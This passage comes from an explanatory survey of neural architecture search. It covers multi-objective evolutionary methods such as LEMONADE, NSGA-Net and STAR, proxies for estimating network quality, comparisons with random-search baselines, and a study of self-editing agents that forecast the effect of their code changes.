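- It can add a connection that skips some layers by replacing the signal $x$ with $(1-\lambda)x + \lambda y$, where $y$ is an earlier layer's output and $\lambda$ starts at zero.

In each case the child starts out as accurate as its parent, and further training puts the new parts to use.

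All three changes make a network larger, but a search for small networks also has to shrink them. Shrinking a network cannot in general preserve its function exactly, so LEMONADE uses approximate morphisms. These remove a layer or a skip connection, delete a half or a quarter of a layer's filters, or replace a convolution with a type that needs less computation. The child network inherits every weight outside the affected layers. The algorithm freezes those weights and trains the affected layers for five passes through the data to imitate the parent's outputs.

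In the main experiment, Elsken and colleagues minimised five objectives: error on CIFAR-10, error on CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes), number of weights, number of arithmetic operations, and latency. The search ran for about five days on 16 graphics processors, or 80 processor-days, compared with 2,000 for the search that produced NASNet. It ended with about 300 networks on the front. The large networks matched NASNet and MobileNet V2, a hand-designed family for phones. Below 100,000 weights, the networks from the search were better than both, and at equal latency they were clearly better.

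A second experiment used only two objectives, error and number of weights, and added a random search with the same number of networks and training time. The table shows the error on CIFAR-10 in per cent, after the team trained every network from scratch in the same way. Networks in the same row are only roughly equal in size.

| Number of weights | LEMONADE | Random search | MobileNet V2 | NASNet |
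|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 50,000 | 8.9 | 10.0 | 11.5 | 12.0 |
| About 200,000 | 5.5 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 6.8 |
| About 1 million | 4.6 | 5.3 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| About 3 million | 3.6 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 3.7 |

LEMONADE beat random search at every size, although the random network in the last row had only 2 million weights. It beat established designs by a large margin only among tiny networks, where even random search matched or beat them. That margin must therefore come partly from the set of designs LEMONADE could draw on, or from shrinking NASNet and MobileNet far below their usual sizes. On ImageNet, a cell that LEMONADE had found on CIFAR-10 had a slightly higher error than NASNet, 28.3% against 26%. Elsken and colleagues blame their training procedure, which they had not tuned.

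Unlike a child in aging evolution, a child in LEMONADE inherits the training its ancestors received, so its score reflects that history as well as its structure. Elsken and colleagues tested whether the front had improved merely because its networks had trained for longer. They trained the first-generation networks from scratch alongside the final ones and concluded that longer training did not explain most of the progress. They also switched off inheritance, the shrinking mutations and the density rule one at a time, and each omission made the front worse.

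### NSGA-II applied to networks

Lu, Whalen and colleagues (2018), a team that included Deb, used NSGA-II in *NSGA-Net* to minimise error and the number of arithmetic operations. They evolved a population of 40 for 20 generations, then for ten more generated the children from a statistical model of the networks tested so far. Each of the 1,200 networks trained for about nine minutes, and the whole search took eight processor-days. A second search, over the same kind of cells as in AmoebaNet, took four processor-days. The resulting network had an error of 2.75% on CIFAR-10, against 2.77% for an AmoebaNet-A of the same size that Lu and colleagues trained in the same way. The search for AmoebaNet had taken 3,150 processor-days. Most of that difference arose because NSGA-Net tested fewer and smaller networks and trained each for less time, so the comparison is little evidence of the merits of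 dominance.

Lu and colleagues had also tried latency as an objective but dropped it because their measurements varied with the make of the processor and even its temperature. Elsken and colleagues kept latency and averaged 5,000 runs on one type of processor to reduce the variation. An operation count is the same on every machine but may be a poor guide to speed, for the reasons given earlier, while latency measured on one device may not hold on another. Such differences also make the methods hard to rank. Lu and colleagues tracked their own progress by hypervolume but could not compare it with other teams' results, because those teams had measured complexity differently and had not published their whole fronts.

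Later work has concentrated on keeping the population spread out. Xue, Jiang and colleagues (2024) describe a "small model trap" in *A Pairwise Comparison Relation-assisted Multi-objective Evolutionary Neural Architecture Search Method*. Early in a search, small networks often have both fewer weights and lower error than large ones. They therefore dominate the large networks, and the search discards some that might eventually have become more accurate.

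The same group found that the search space itself also causes clustering. In *A Multi-objective Evolutionary Algorithm Based on Bi-population with Uniform Sampling* (2026), Xue, Jiang and colleagues drew 5,000 random designs from a common search space, and the vast majority needed between 300 and 400 million operations. Far more descriptions lead to medium-sized networks than to very small or very large ones, so a random starting population hardly covers the ends of the front. Their method, MOEA-BUS, divides the range of operation counts into equal intervals and draws starting designs from each. The smallest and largest designs form a population of 25, and the medium ones form another of 75. Both evolve by non-dominated sorting and crowding distance, and the best designs from the first population also join the second.

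On ImageNet, the four networks the team selected ranged from 77.67% accuracy with 289 million operations to 80.03% with 610 million. The search reportedly took 0.3 processor-days, but this excludes the time spent training the very large network that provided all candidates' starting weights. NSGA-Net had no such network, so the two search times are not comparable.

### When there are too many objectives

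Nothing in the definition of dominance limits the number of objectives, and a designer might well want to add memory, energy use and accuracy on several kinds of data. But dominance soon stops telling designs apart. Take two random designs and $m$ independent objectives, with no ties. The first design is better on any one objective with probability 1/2, and better on all of them with probability $2^{-m}$. The same holds for the second design, so the probability that either dominates the other is

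$$2 \times 2^{-m} = 2^{1-m}$$

This is 1/2 for two objectives, 1/16 for five and 1/512 for ten. Allmendinger and colleagues checked the effect on artificial problems with 1,024 possible solutions each. With two objectives, less than 5% of all solutions were on the true Pareto front. With seven it was about half, and with 20 more than 99%.

When nearly the whole pool belongs to the first front, an evolutionary search has little to select on. NSGA-II then selects by crowding distance alone, which favours designs that are unlike the others, even if they are poor on most objectives. *Quantifying the effects of objective space dimension* (2007) reports an experiment in which random search compared favourably with a well-known multi-objective algorithm on ten objectives, even though each was fairly easy for an evolutionary algorithm to optimise separately.

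Real objectives depart from the formula's assumption of independence. Accuracy usually conflicts with speed, which makes dominance rarer than the formula predicts, while objectives that rise and fall together make it more common. In LEMONADE's five-objective run, networks that did well on CIFAR-10 also did well on CIFAR-100, and the front for those two objectives alone had only a few members. Weights, operations and latency also tend to grow together, so the run's five objectives probably weakened selection much less than five independent ones would have.

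Crowding distance has a fault of its own, which begins at three objectives. With two, sorting a front by latency puts it in exactly the reverse order of sorting by error, so a design has the same neighbours both times. With more, the neighbours may differ from one objective to the next. Zheng and Doerr give an example with four objectives, this time to be maximised:

| Design | Objective 1 | Objective 2 | Objective 3 | Objective 4 |
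|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 101 | 99 | 0 | 200 |
| Q | 99 | 101 | 0 | 200 |
| R | 0 | 200 | 101 | 99 |
| S | 0 | 200 | 99 | 101 |
| T | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

P and Q are nearly identical, and so are R and S, while T is far from all four. But on every objective, T's value of 100 falls between a 99 and a 101. Its crowding distance is therefore about 0.08, by far the lowest of the five, so NSGA-II would remove it first. Zheng and Doerr prove that on a very simple problem in which every solution belongs on the front, NSGA-II with three or more objectives misses a fixed share of the front for a time that grows exponentially with the problem's size, even if the population is several times larger than the front.

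*A tutorial on multiobjective optimization* takes the opposite view, listing as an advantage of methods like NSGA-II that more objectives cause them no problems. That is fair for computing time, since sorting by dominance stays fast, but it is hard to reconcile with the proof and the experiments on what the search finds.

The simplest remedy is to have fewer objectives. A goal with a known limit can become a constraint, such as taking at most 50 ms, with no credit for being faster. That leaves one objective in the example, and the best design is C. Turning seven of ten independent objectives into constraints raises the chance that one of two acceptable designs dominates the other from 1/512 to 1/4. Deb and colleagues built constraints into NSGA-II by changing the definition of dominance so that a design within the limits dominates any design outside them. Constraints also suit requirements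 that no gain elsewhere should offset, as with some safety requirements. The drawback is that a network at 51 ms is rejected however accurate it is.

NSGA-III, a 2014 successor to NSGA-II, keeps all the objectives and replaces crowding distance with reference points spread evenly over the range of possible compromises. It assigns each design to the nearest point and gives priority to designs whose point has few others assigned to it. Zheng and Doerr mention a later analysis showing that NSGA-III avoids the failure they proved for NSGA-II. But the number of points needed for an even spread grows quickly with the number of objectives. Dividing each objective into ten steps requires 66 points for three objectives and 92,378 for ten.

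Another option is to select by hypervolume, as the algorithm SMS-EMOA does, and drop the design whose loss would shrink the total least. In the example, this removes E first and then C, which contributes 2 when the next smallest contribution is 10. Being unusual isn't enough to keep a design, because only the region that it alone dominates counts. But the time to compute hypervolumes often rises steeply with the number of objectives, and the choice of reference point affects which designs survive. Zheng and Doerr observe that none of these alternatives has become as accepted in practice as NSGA-II.

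### Choosing from the front

Even a good search returns a set of options that dominance cannot rank. Deb and colleagues note that without more information, none of them is better than another. A person has to supply that information, and may find this easier when looking at the actual options than when guessing at weights beforehand. Going from D to F lowers the error by half a percentage point and adds 40 ms. That delay hardly matters for software that sorts photographs overnight, but a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers another 1.2 metres before the system can react.

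## Estimating a candidate's quality without full training

A search that trains every candidate in full is very slow. *How Powerful are Performance Predictors in Neural Architecture Search?* (White, Zela and colleagues, 2021) reports that each network in one collection of small image classifiers takes about five hours to train on a single graphics processor, so a thousand would take about 208 days. Researchers therefore score most candidates with a proxy, a quick measurement that stands in for the result of full training. The proxy only has to put designs in the right order, not predict their accuracy, because tournament selection and Pareto dominance depend only on which of two designs is better.

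### Measuring a ranking

The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Kendall's tau, which counts how many pairs of designs the proxy puts in the true order:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} - \text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Tau is 1 for a perfect ranking, about 0 for a random one and −1 for a reversed one. Suppose the true order, from best to worst, is A B C D E and a proxy ranks the designs B A C E D. The proxy reverses two of the ten pairs, A–B and D–E, so tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6, but it puts the wrong design first. A second proxy that ranks them A B E D C reverses three pairs and has a tau of only 0.4, yet it puts the best design first. Tau gives mistakes among the worst designs the same weight as mistakes among the best, although the purpose of a search is mainly to find the best. Spearman's coefficient, another common measure, compares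 the designs' positions in the two rankings. It is 0.8 for the first proxy, so values of the two measures are not interchangeable.

Finding the true order of the designs requires training all of them. A few teams have done this for a whole search space and published the results. NAS-Bench-101 covers about 423,000 networks trained on CIFAR-10. *NAS-Bench-201* (Dong and Yang, 2020) is smaller but more detailed. Each design is a cell with six connections, and each connection has one of five operations, which gives $5^6 = 15{,}625$ designs. Only 6,466 of these are distinct. Dong and Yang trained every design on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-16-120, a reduced version of ImageNet with 120 classes and images of 16 by 16 pixels. They recorded the accuracy after each of 200 passes through the data.

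A search can look up a result in such a table instead of training a network. Aging evolution with a simulated budget of 12,000 seconds finished in 0.02 seconds. However, only small spaces can be covered completely, and all designs share one set of training settings, which may suit some better than others. For a space of about $10^{18}$ designs, NAS-Bench-301 uses a model fitted to about 60,000 trained networks, so the results used as ground truth are themselves predictions.

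### Short training

The most obvious shortcut, which the AmoebaNet search used, is to train each candidate briefly, often in a smaller version or on less data. This assumes that the candidates that perform best early on will also perform best after full training. The assumption fails when some designs learn quickly at first and then stop improving.

The learning rate schedule of the short run matters as much as its length. Training usually starts with a high learning rate and lowers it gradually so that the weights can settle. When Dong and Yang compressed the whole schedule into 12 passes on CIFAR-10, the resulting accuracy had a correlation of 0.91 with accuracy after full training. When they instead stopped the 200-pass schedule after 12 passes, the correlation was 0.75. Stopping it after 100 passes raised the correlation only to 0.79, because the learning rate was still high.

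In NAS-Bench-201, aging evolution used the compressed 12-pass training runs to score candidates. The networks it found averaged 93.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after full training, while the best design in the table reaches 94.4%. Random search with the same short runs reached 93.7%, so most of this success did not depend on evolution.

### One shared network

LEMONADE reduces training by passing weights from parent to child. A shared network, or supernet, lets all candidates use the same weights. In NAS-Bench-201 it would contain all five operations on each of the six connections, or 30 operations per cell, and each of the 15,625 designs would use one operation per connection. At each training step, the software typically picks a candidate at random, switches off the other operations and updates the candidate's weights. Later it scores a candidate by switching on only that candidate's operations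 and measuring accuracy on validation data, with no further training.

Weight sharing assumes that weights trained as a compromise between thousands of designs rank those designs as their own weights would. Dong and Yang found correlations between estimated and true accuracy from about zero to 0.90, depending on the method and on how batch normalisation was handled. Many image networks use batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the signal by its average and spread. Values accumulated during training mix data from many candidates. For a method called SETN, the correlation rose from 0.09 with accumulated values to 0.90 when the software recalculated them for the candidate under test.

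For DARTS, which trains all the options together as a weighted mixture, the correlation was below 0.04 either way. DARTS selected a cell that passes its input through unchanged on every connection and has an accuracy of 54.3%. Dong and Yang suspect that this poor result was partly due to the method's settings, which its designers had chosen for another search space.

*Evaluating Efficient Performance Estimators of Neural Architectures* (Ning, Tang and colleagues, 2020) found that, in most of the search spaces tested, a shared network is also better at identifying bad designs than at distinguishing between good ones. In NAS-Bench-301, after 1,000 passes of training, tau was 0.38, and only 14% of the designs that the shared network ranked in the top 5% were in the true top 5%. Ranking by loss instead of accuracy raised tau to 0.51 and the share to 31%, because loss uses all the output probabilities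 and so produces fewer near-ties. Early in training, the shared network is also biased towards simple designs, which learn faster. In a multi-objective search, this would worsen the "small model trap" that Xue and colleagues described.

### Scores computed before training

Zero-cost proxies need no training. The software gives a candidate random weights, usually passes a single batch of data through it and computes a score. One score, nwot, compares which units are on or off for each image. A unit is off when the network replaces its negative value with zero. The score is higher when the on-off patterns differ more between images, on the theory that a network that already separates images will learn to classify them more easily. Another score, snip, estimates how much removing each weight would change the loss and adds up the estimates.

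Krishnakumar, White and colleagues (2022), in *NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero*, computed 13 scores of this kind for designs on 28 tasks and published them as a further table. Each score took 2.6 seconds on average to compute. Two of the 13, the number of weights and the number of arithmetic operations, were deliberately trivial. Over all tasks, nwot and the operation count ranked designs best. Snip and several others did well on NAS-Bench-201, but elsewhere they did worse on average than both trivial scores. On some tasks, such as estimating the layout of a room, every score did badly.

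Ning and colleagues reached a similar result with eight scores. On NAS-Bench-201 and NAS-Bench-301, all except nwot (which they call relu_logdet) ranked designs less accurately than the number of weights did. The synflow score had a tau of 0.57 on the first benchmark and 0.20 on the second. Most scores also produced similar rankings when Ning and colleagues replaced the images with random noise, so these scores can hardly reflect how well a design suits a particular task.

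Some of the scores appear to measure little more than a network's size. The table gives Krishnakumar and colleagues' figures for how closely a few of them follow the number of weights, with the networks' actual accuracy for comparison.

| Quantity | Correlation with number of weights, NAS-Bench-101 | Correlation with number of weights, NAS-Bench-301 |
|---|---|---|
| zen-score | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| nwot | 0.74 | 0.95 |
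| synflow | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| snip | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Actual accuracy | 0.09 | 0.47 |

Size predicts accuracy fairly well in one of these spaces and hardly at all in the other, so a proxy that only matches the parameter count's performance is not very useful. A proxy that tracks size is especially a problem in a multi-objective search. If the proxy simply rises with size, and the search also tries to minimise size, no design dominates another of a different size, and selection has no basis for choosing between them. The survey *Efficient Evaluation Methods for Neural Architecture Search* (2023) concludes that methods without training are usually not good enough in practice. They may still be useful for discarding obviously poor candidates or as inputs to a better predictor.

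### Learned predictors

A learned predictor is a model that estimates a design's accuracy from its description, after being fitted to a sample of fully trained designs. Training the sample takes a lot of computation, but each later prediction takes less than a second. White and colleagues compared 31 proxies of all kinds under 154 combinations of set-up time and time per prediction. On CIFAR-10 in NAS-Bench-201, only seven of the 31 were the best for at least one combination. With enough set-up time to train about 55 networks, the best was XGBoost, a model made of many small decision trees, with a tau of 0.73.

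Adding zero-cost scores to a design's description can greatly improve predictions of its quality. Krishnakumar and colleagues trained XGBoost on 100 designs from NAS-Bench-201 and tested it on 1,000 others. Spearman's coefficient for CIFAR-100 was 0.64 with the description alone and 0.91 with 13 scores added. The scores alone also gave 0.91.

A predictor is reliable only for designs similar to those it was fitted to, and a search soon moves away from those designs. Choosing the designs with the highest predicted quality also favours those whose quality the predictor overestimates. Many searches therefore train some of the chosen candidates as the search proceeds and refit the predictor to the results.

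*SiamNAS* (Zhou, Neri and colleagues, 2025) predicts directly whether one design dominates another on error, number of weights and number of operations. Its training pairs come from 600 NAS-Bench-201 designs with known results. Two identical copies of a small network each turn one design into 32 numbers, and a further network uses the difference between the two lists to estimate whether the first design dominates the second. Seven such predictors vote on whether design X dominates Y and, if not, on whether Y dominates X. The vote was right in about 92% of cases, but most random pairs show no dominance, so a predictor that always answered "no" would also be right most of the time. The F1 score, which penalises both missed and falsely predicted dominance, was between 0.7 and 0.8.

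The search is a version of NSGA-II with a population of 50 and 2,000 generations. Crowding distance requires an actual error for each design, which the search doesn't have, so it fills the last places in the population with the largest networks. In all ten runs on CIFAR-10, it found the design with the lowest error in the table, 5.63%. On the other two datasets, it came within about 1.4 percentage points of the best.

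Zhou and colleagues report a search time of 0.01 processor-days, or about 14 minutes. This leaves out the 600 training runs, whose results they looked up. White and colleagues give five hours per network, so those runs would take about 125 days on one processor of an older type. SiamNAS searches very quickly, but it needs a large sample of trained networks, and several competing methods used only about 100. The benchmark is also too small to show whether the evolutionary search was necessary. At 50 children per generation, the search produced about 100,000 candidates in a space of 15,625 designs, so the predictor could have compared every design without evolution.

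### From small models to large ones

Even a perfect ranking of small networks would not help if the order changed when engineers enlarged them. Suppose design X has a loss of 3.0 and design Y has a loss of 3.1. Making both ten times larger lowers X's loss to 2.6 and Y's to 2.5. Y is the better choice at the larger size, but tests on the small versions alone would not show this.

Dong and Yang found broadly similar rankings on their three image datasets, although the agreement dropped sharply among the best designs. Oddly, accuracy on ImageNet-16-120 correlated more strongly with accuracy after the 12-pass run on CIFAR-10 (0.91) than with accuracy after full training on CIFAR-10 (0.83). The networks were the same size on all three datasets, so these results are not evidence that rankings hold when networks are enlarged.

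Earlier searches did enlarge their designs, with mixed results: AmoebaNet's cells held up on ImageNet, LEMONADE's less well.

There is less evidence for language models. NAS-Bench-NLP, one of the benchmarks that White and colleagues used, holds results for 14,000 recurrent network designs trained on a small collection of text. These networks process text one token at a time and differ greatly from current large language models. The search by Woehrle and colleagues used small models of a more current kind, but success on one small dataset didn't carry over even to another small one. These results don't establish that a ranking of small language models holds for large ones. Testing that directly would require training the same set of designs at several sizes, which would take much of the computation that the proxy was meant to save.

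### Forecasting the effect of a code change

Agents that edit only their own harness have no network to train, but each new version must still attempt a set of tasks before anyone knows whether the edit helped. *Predict Before You Modify* (Xie, Xu and Jiang, 2026) adds a forecast before this test. It builds on Hyperagents, a system in which an agent can also edit its own method of making changes.

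The forecaster is a program that calls a language model with frozen weights. It receives the parent agent, the parent's results, the archive of earlier versions and the proposed code change. In the coding experiments, it estimates the probabilities of four outcomes for each task: a working solution, a solution that fails the tests, an unfinished run or no solution. If the predicted score, corrected for the forecaster's average past error, is below the parent's actual score, the agent receives the forecast and may revise its change once. In one case, an edit broke the program by leaving part of the prompt outside its quotation marks. The forecaster gave each task an 88% probability of ending unfinished, the agent repaired the code, and the new version solved 11 tasks.

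Unlike the proxies used in architecture search, the forecast never replaces testing, because every new version still attempts at least a preliminary set of tasks. This limits how much testing the forecast can save, but it also provides a steady record of the forecaster's errors. Every five generations the agent proposes an improved forecaster, which replaces the current one only if it predicts the next five results better. In the coding runs, the proposed forecaster had the lower error on individual tasks in 19 of 28 comparisons.

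Xie and colleagues ran each method five times for 40 generations. On 166 held-out coding tasks, of which the starting agent solved 16.3%, the median gain was 13.3 percentage points with forecasts and 5.4 without. But the runs with forecasts used an average of 170 million tokens, compared with 49 million without them. With equal token budgets, the best score found so far, averaged over the run, was 10.9% higher with forecasts.

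Part of that advantage may come simply from letting the agent revise its draft. Xie and colleagues tested this with a version that revises every change once without a forecast. At equal budgets, the forecasting method scored 1.2 points higher on a 100-point scale, with a 95% interval from −6.3 to 4.8.

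## What architecture search has achieved

Architecture search produced some of the most accurate image classifiers of the late 2010s, and since 2024 companies have used it to make large language models cheaper to run. Researchers dispute how much of these networks' quality came from the search and how much came from the people who chose the components the search could use and tuned the training.

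### Searched image networks

*Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers* (2017) started from trivially simple networks and evolved a classifier with 94.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10. AmoebaNet set a record on ImageNet a year later. Both searches optimised only for accuracy.

Researchers then turned to networks for phones, which also have to be fast. MnasNet, a Google network from 2018, came from reinforcement learning. Its search trained thousands of candidates from scratch and gave each design $a$ the score

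$$r(a) = Q(a) \times \left(\frac{T(a)}{T_0}\right)^{\beta}$$

where $Q$ is accuracy, $T$ is latency, $T_0$ is the target latency and $\beta$ is a negative number. With $\beta = -0.07$, doubling the latency costs a design about 5% of its score. Like a weighted sum, this formula makes somebody choose the exchange rate in advance. Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?*, typically needed seven searches with different values of $\beta$ to get a network of the right speed. They replaced the formula with one that penalises any distance from the target, above or below it, and then needed only one.

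They also retrained four well-known phone networks with nearly identical settings. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet; the latencies are simulated.

| Network | Designed by | Latency (ms) | Published accuracy (%) | Accuracy after retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | People | 77.2 | 72.0 | 73.3 |
| MnasNet-B1 | Search | 84.5 | 74.5 | 74.5 |
| ProxylessNAS | Search | 84.4 | 74.6 | 74.9 |
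| MobileNetV3 | Search and people | 58.5 | 75.2 | 75.3 |

In published results, MnasNet was 2.5 points more accurate than the hand-designed MobileNetV2. With equal training the lead was 1.2 points, so about half of the published lead came from better training. MnasNet was also slower. MobileNetV3 is a clearer success because it is both faster and more accurate than MobileNetV2.

Two later methods reduced the computation needed for search in other ways. EfficientNet (2019) used search to find a small network, then enlarged it by a fixed rule. The result matched the accuracy of the largest AmoebaNet with about an eighth of the weights. With Once-for-All (2020), engineers train one large network and then cut out a smaller one for each type of device, without further training.

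### The case against the search

If a network found by search has an error of 2.8%, and a random design from the same search space reaches the same error when trained the same way, the search has contributed nothing. The low error is due to the people who filled the space with good designs and to the training recipe.

*Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) distinguishes two random baselines for judging a search method. Random sampling returns a single randomly drawn design, which shows how good a typical design is. Random search is harder to beat because it tries many designs and keeps the best. Many papers on new search methods included neither baseline, or gave the random method very little computation.

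Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tested random search with a fair computing budget. They used two search spaces from DARTS, the weighted-mixture method. One contains cells for image networks and the other cells for recurrent language models, which they tested on the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text. Their simpler method stops training poor candidates early. Every design gets one pass through the data, the best quarter get four times as much training, and so on up to 300 passes. With this method they tested more than 300 designs on text, compared with 8 random designs in the DARTS paper, and more than 700 on images, compared with 24. Their second method trains a shared network on random designs, uses it to score thousands more, and trains the most promising from scratch.

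| Method | Perplexity on Penn Treebank | Error on CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random designs in the DARTS paper | 59.4 | 3.29 |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03 |
| Random search with a shared network | 55.5 | 2.85 |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 | 2.78 |

Most of DARTS's published lead over random designs disappears, but the random methods didn't clearly win either. When Li and Talwalkar repeated the third method with other random seeds, perplexity rose to 56.5, and its error on images averaged 2.92% over six runs. The method also needed some tuning. On text, a hand-designed network with a perplexity of 54.4 beat every entry in the table. Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 recent conference papers on architecture search and found that none included everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

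*Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search* (Yu, Sciuto and colleagues, 2019) compared ten runs each of three search methods with single designs chosen at random. The methods were DARTS, ENAS (which uses reinforcement learning) and NAO (which uses a learned predictor). On text, the random designs had an average perplexity of 60.1. ENAS averaged 59.9 and DARTS 60.6, differences from the random designs that could be due to chance, while NAO was significantly worse at 62.0. On CIFAR-10, all three methods beat the random designs, but by less than half a percentage point.

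This could mean that the space held nothing much better, or that the methods failed to find it. To find out which, Yu and colleagues tested the methods on spaces where they knew the accuracy of every design. In one of these, NAS-Bench-101, which contains 423,000 image networks, better designs existed and the methods failed to find them. The best design reaches 95.1% accuracy, but the best that any of the three methods found in ten runs reached 93.3% and ranked 19,552nd. ENAS had only a 7% chance of beating a random search with the same budget.

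Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, widened the comparison to eight methods and five image datasets. For each combination they trained eight searched and eight random designs from the method's own space, and computed

$$RI = 100 \times \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{search}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{random}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{random}}}$$

Across 40 combinations of eight search methods and five datasets, the searched designs were worse than the random ones in 13. Scores relative to the random designs ranged from −3.4 to 2.9, and most were within 1 of zero. NSGA-Net, the only evolutionary method, scored −0.5 on CIFAR-10 and between 0.4 and 2.0 on the other four datasets. Its average was the highest of the eight methods, but with so few runs this is weak evidence for evolution.

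Yang and colleagues then measured what else affects accuracy. They trained 214 random designs from the DARTS space on CIFAR-10. Accuracy ranged from 96.2% to 97.6%, so even a perfect search of that space could gain very little. Replacing the available operations with deliberately inferior ones lowered accuracy by only 0.18 points on average, while changing the training recipe changed it by more than three points. The best of eight random designs trained with the full recipe reached 98.15%, a quarter of a point below the record at the time. Changing only the random seed moved a network's accuracy by 0.13 points on average, enough to change the designs' ranking (Kendall's tau between two seeds was 0.48).

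### Where search beats random designs

Bender and colleagues accepted that CIFAR-10 was a poor test of the benefits of search, so they used ImageNet and set a latency target, as a company designing for a particular phone would. Their method, TuNAS, combines reinforcement learning with a shared network. They compared it with random search in three search spaces of increasing size, limiting the random designs to those with a latency within a millisecond of the target.

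| Search space | Possible designs | Best of 50 random designs (%) | TuNAS (%) | Earlier network from a similar space (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProxylessNAS | $10^{21}$ | 74.0 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
| ProxylessNAS, enlarged | $10^{28}$ | 73.2 | 75.3 | 74.8 |
| Based on MobileNetV3 | $10^{43}$ | 73.5 | 75.2 | 75.3 |

TuNAS beat random search in every space, although the random searches used two to three times as much computation. Its lead in accuracy grew from one point to about two in the larger spaces, mainly because the random designs got worse, while the accuracy of its own networks hardly changed. So in these experiments a good search let designers leave more decisions open without losing accuracy, which saves human work, but its networks only about equalled those that others had already found.

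The same experiments suggest that both the space and the search deserve credit. The smallest space fixes the number of filters in each layer at values close to those found by the MnasNet search. When Bender and colleagues replaced these values with simple doubling rules and searched again, accuracy fell by 1.0 to 1.5 points. Random designs in the original space therefore benefited from an earlier search. In the space based on MobileNetV3, the best of 50 random designs matched MobileNetV2's accuracy in about a quarter less time, so much of the speed came from parts that people had put into the space. Searching that space with TuNAS then added 1.7 points of accuracy at a similar latency.

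Yu and colleagues' own results support another reply to the criticism. They blamed much of the failure on the shared network, whose ranking of the larger NAS-Bench-101 designs correlated only weakly with the true ranking (Kendall's tau of about 0.2). When ENAS and NAO used the true accuracies from the benchmark's table instead, their chances of beating random search rose from 7% and 62% to 90% and 92%. The criticism therefore applies more to some of the proxies used to save compute than to search itself, although few people have enough compute to search without a proxy.

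None of this directly refutes Real and colleagues' finding that evolution beat random search. Li and Talwalkar object that the random search in that comparison trained every candidate for the full allotted time, when stopping the poor ones early would have used far less compute. That is a fair criticism of the baseline, but evolution could stop its poor candidates early too.

### Transformers, and whether improvements transfer

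Nearly all large language models are variants of the Transformer, which researchers at Google designed by hand in 2017. Each of its layers has two parts. Attention lets every token collect information from earlier tokens, with weights computed from the text itself, and a feed-forward network processes each token separately. While writing a reply, the model caches intermediate attention results for all earlier tokens. This cache grows with the length of the text and takes up a lot of memory.

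In 2019, David So, Chen Liang and Quoc Le applied evolutionary search to the Transformer. They put the original design into the first generation and evolved it on English-to-German translation. In their own tests, the resulting Evolved Transformer used 38% fewer weights to match the translation quality of a large Transformer. Yu and colleagues knew of only two searches that reported results for several random seeds, and this was one of them. In 2021, So and other colleagues evolved the individual operations in a Transformer's program. Most of the gain of the resulting model, Primer, came from two small changes: squaring the output of the activation function, and adding a short convolution after each of attention's three input projections. In the team's own tests, Primer needed a quarter of the usual training computation at 500 million weights.

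A real improvement in architecture should work in other people's codebases. Sharan Narang, Hyung Won Chung and colleagues tested this in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). They rebuilt many published modifications, most of them designed by hand, in a single codebase. Most brought no meaningful improvement, and most of those that did were either minor or originally developed in that same codebase. Narang and colleagues suspect that the gains depend heavily on implementation details.

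Results for searched networks also vary between training setups. The ENAS team reported a perplexity of 56.3 on the Penn Treebank. Li and Talwalkar could not reproduce this with the released code, and the same design reached only 58.6 in the DARTS codebase. This worsening of 2.3 points is larger than the differences between most of the methods they compared. In contrast, the retrained MobileNetV2 improved by 1.3 points with no change to its architecture. A developer who adopts a searched design therefore has to measure the gain again.

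### Evolving hybrid language models

Thomas, Parnichkun and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, applied evolutionary multi-objective search to a wide range of language-model designs. The team works at Liquid AI, a company that develops models. Its search space rests on the observation that many kinds of layer compute the same type of sum:

$$y_i = \sum_{j} T_{ij}(x)\, x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector representing token $j$, $y_i$ is the layer's output for token $i$, and $T_{ij}(x)$ determines how much token $j$ contributes to that output. Attention computes $T_{ij}$ by comparing the two tokens. In a convolution, $T_{ij}$ depends on the distance between them. In a recurrence, it is a product of all the steps from $j$ to $i$, so the layer only has to store a running summary, and its memory use doesn't grow with the length of the text. When $T_{ij}$ is zero unless $i = j$, the layer processes each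 token separately, as a feed-forward network does.

STAR encodes each layer as five digits. The first gives the type of layer. The second and third specify which other layers it shares weights with, and how. The last two do the same for intermediate results, such as those stored in an attention cache. In the four-layer design 21211–31112–21221–32112, the first and third layers are of type 2 and share weights, while the second and fourth are of type 3 and share intermediate results. Two attention layers that share results this way need only one cache between them. After crossover and mutation, the software repairs any child with invalid connections, such as weight sharing between layers of different types.

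Thomas and colleagues first compared three evolutionary algorithms. An ordinary genetic algorithm produced models that predicted slightly better than NSGA-II's but were larger. They chose NSGA-II, which also kept the population more varied. In the main runs, they evolved 16 designs, each with 24 layers, for 18 generations. They trained every candidate from scratch on 1.3 billion tokens and trained the selected ones again on 5 billion. To save computation, they also tried evolving a block of eight layers and stacking copies of it, but this worked less well than evolving the full model. Evolving narrower models also gave good designs, but fewer of them.

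The table compares some of the results with a modernised Transformer and a hybrid that alternates between recurrences and attention. The weight counts exclude the layers that turn tokens into numbers. The cache sizes are for a text of 4,096 tokens, and the scores are the average accuracy on five benchmarks for the small models and six for the large ones.

| Model | Weights | Cache (MB) | Perplexity | Score (%) |
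|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Transformer | 85 million | 150 | 7.3 | 48.8 |
| Small hybrid | 80 million | 25 | 7.2 | 49.5 |
| Evolved for quality | 79 million | 100 | 7.0 | 51.0 |
| Evolved for quality and small cache | 77 million | 16 | 7.2 | 49.5 |
| Large Transformer | 1.2 billion | 805 | 5.9 | 57.4 |
| Large hybrid | 1.1 billion | 136 | 5.7 | 59.0 |
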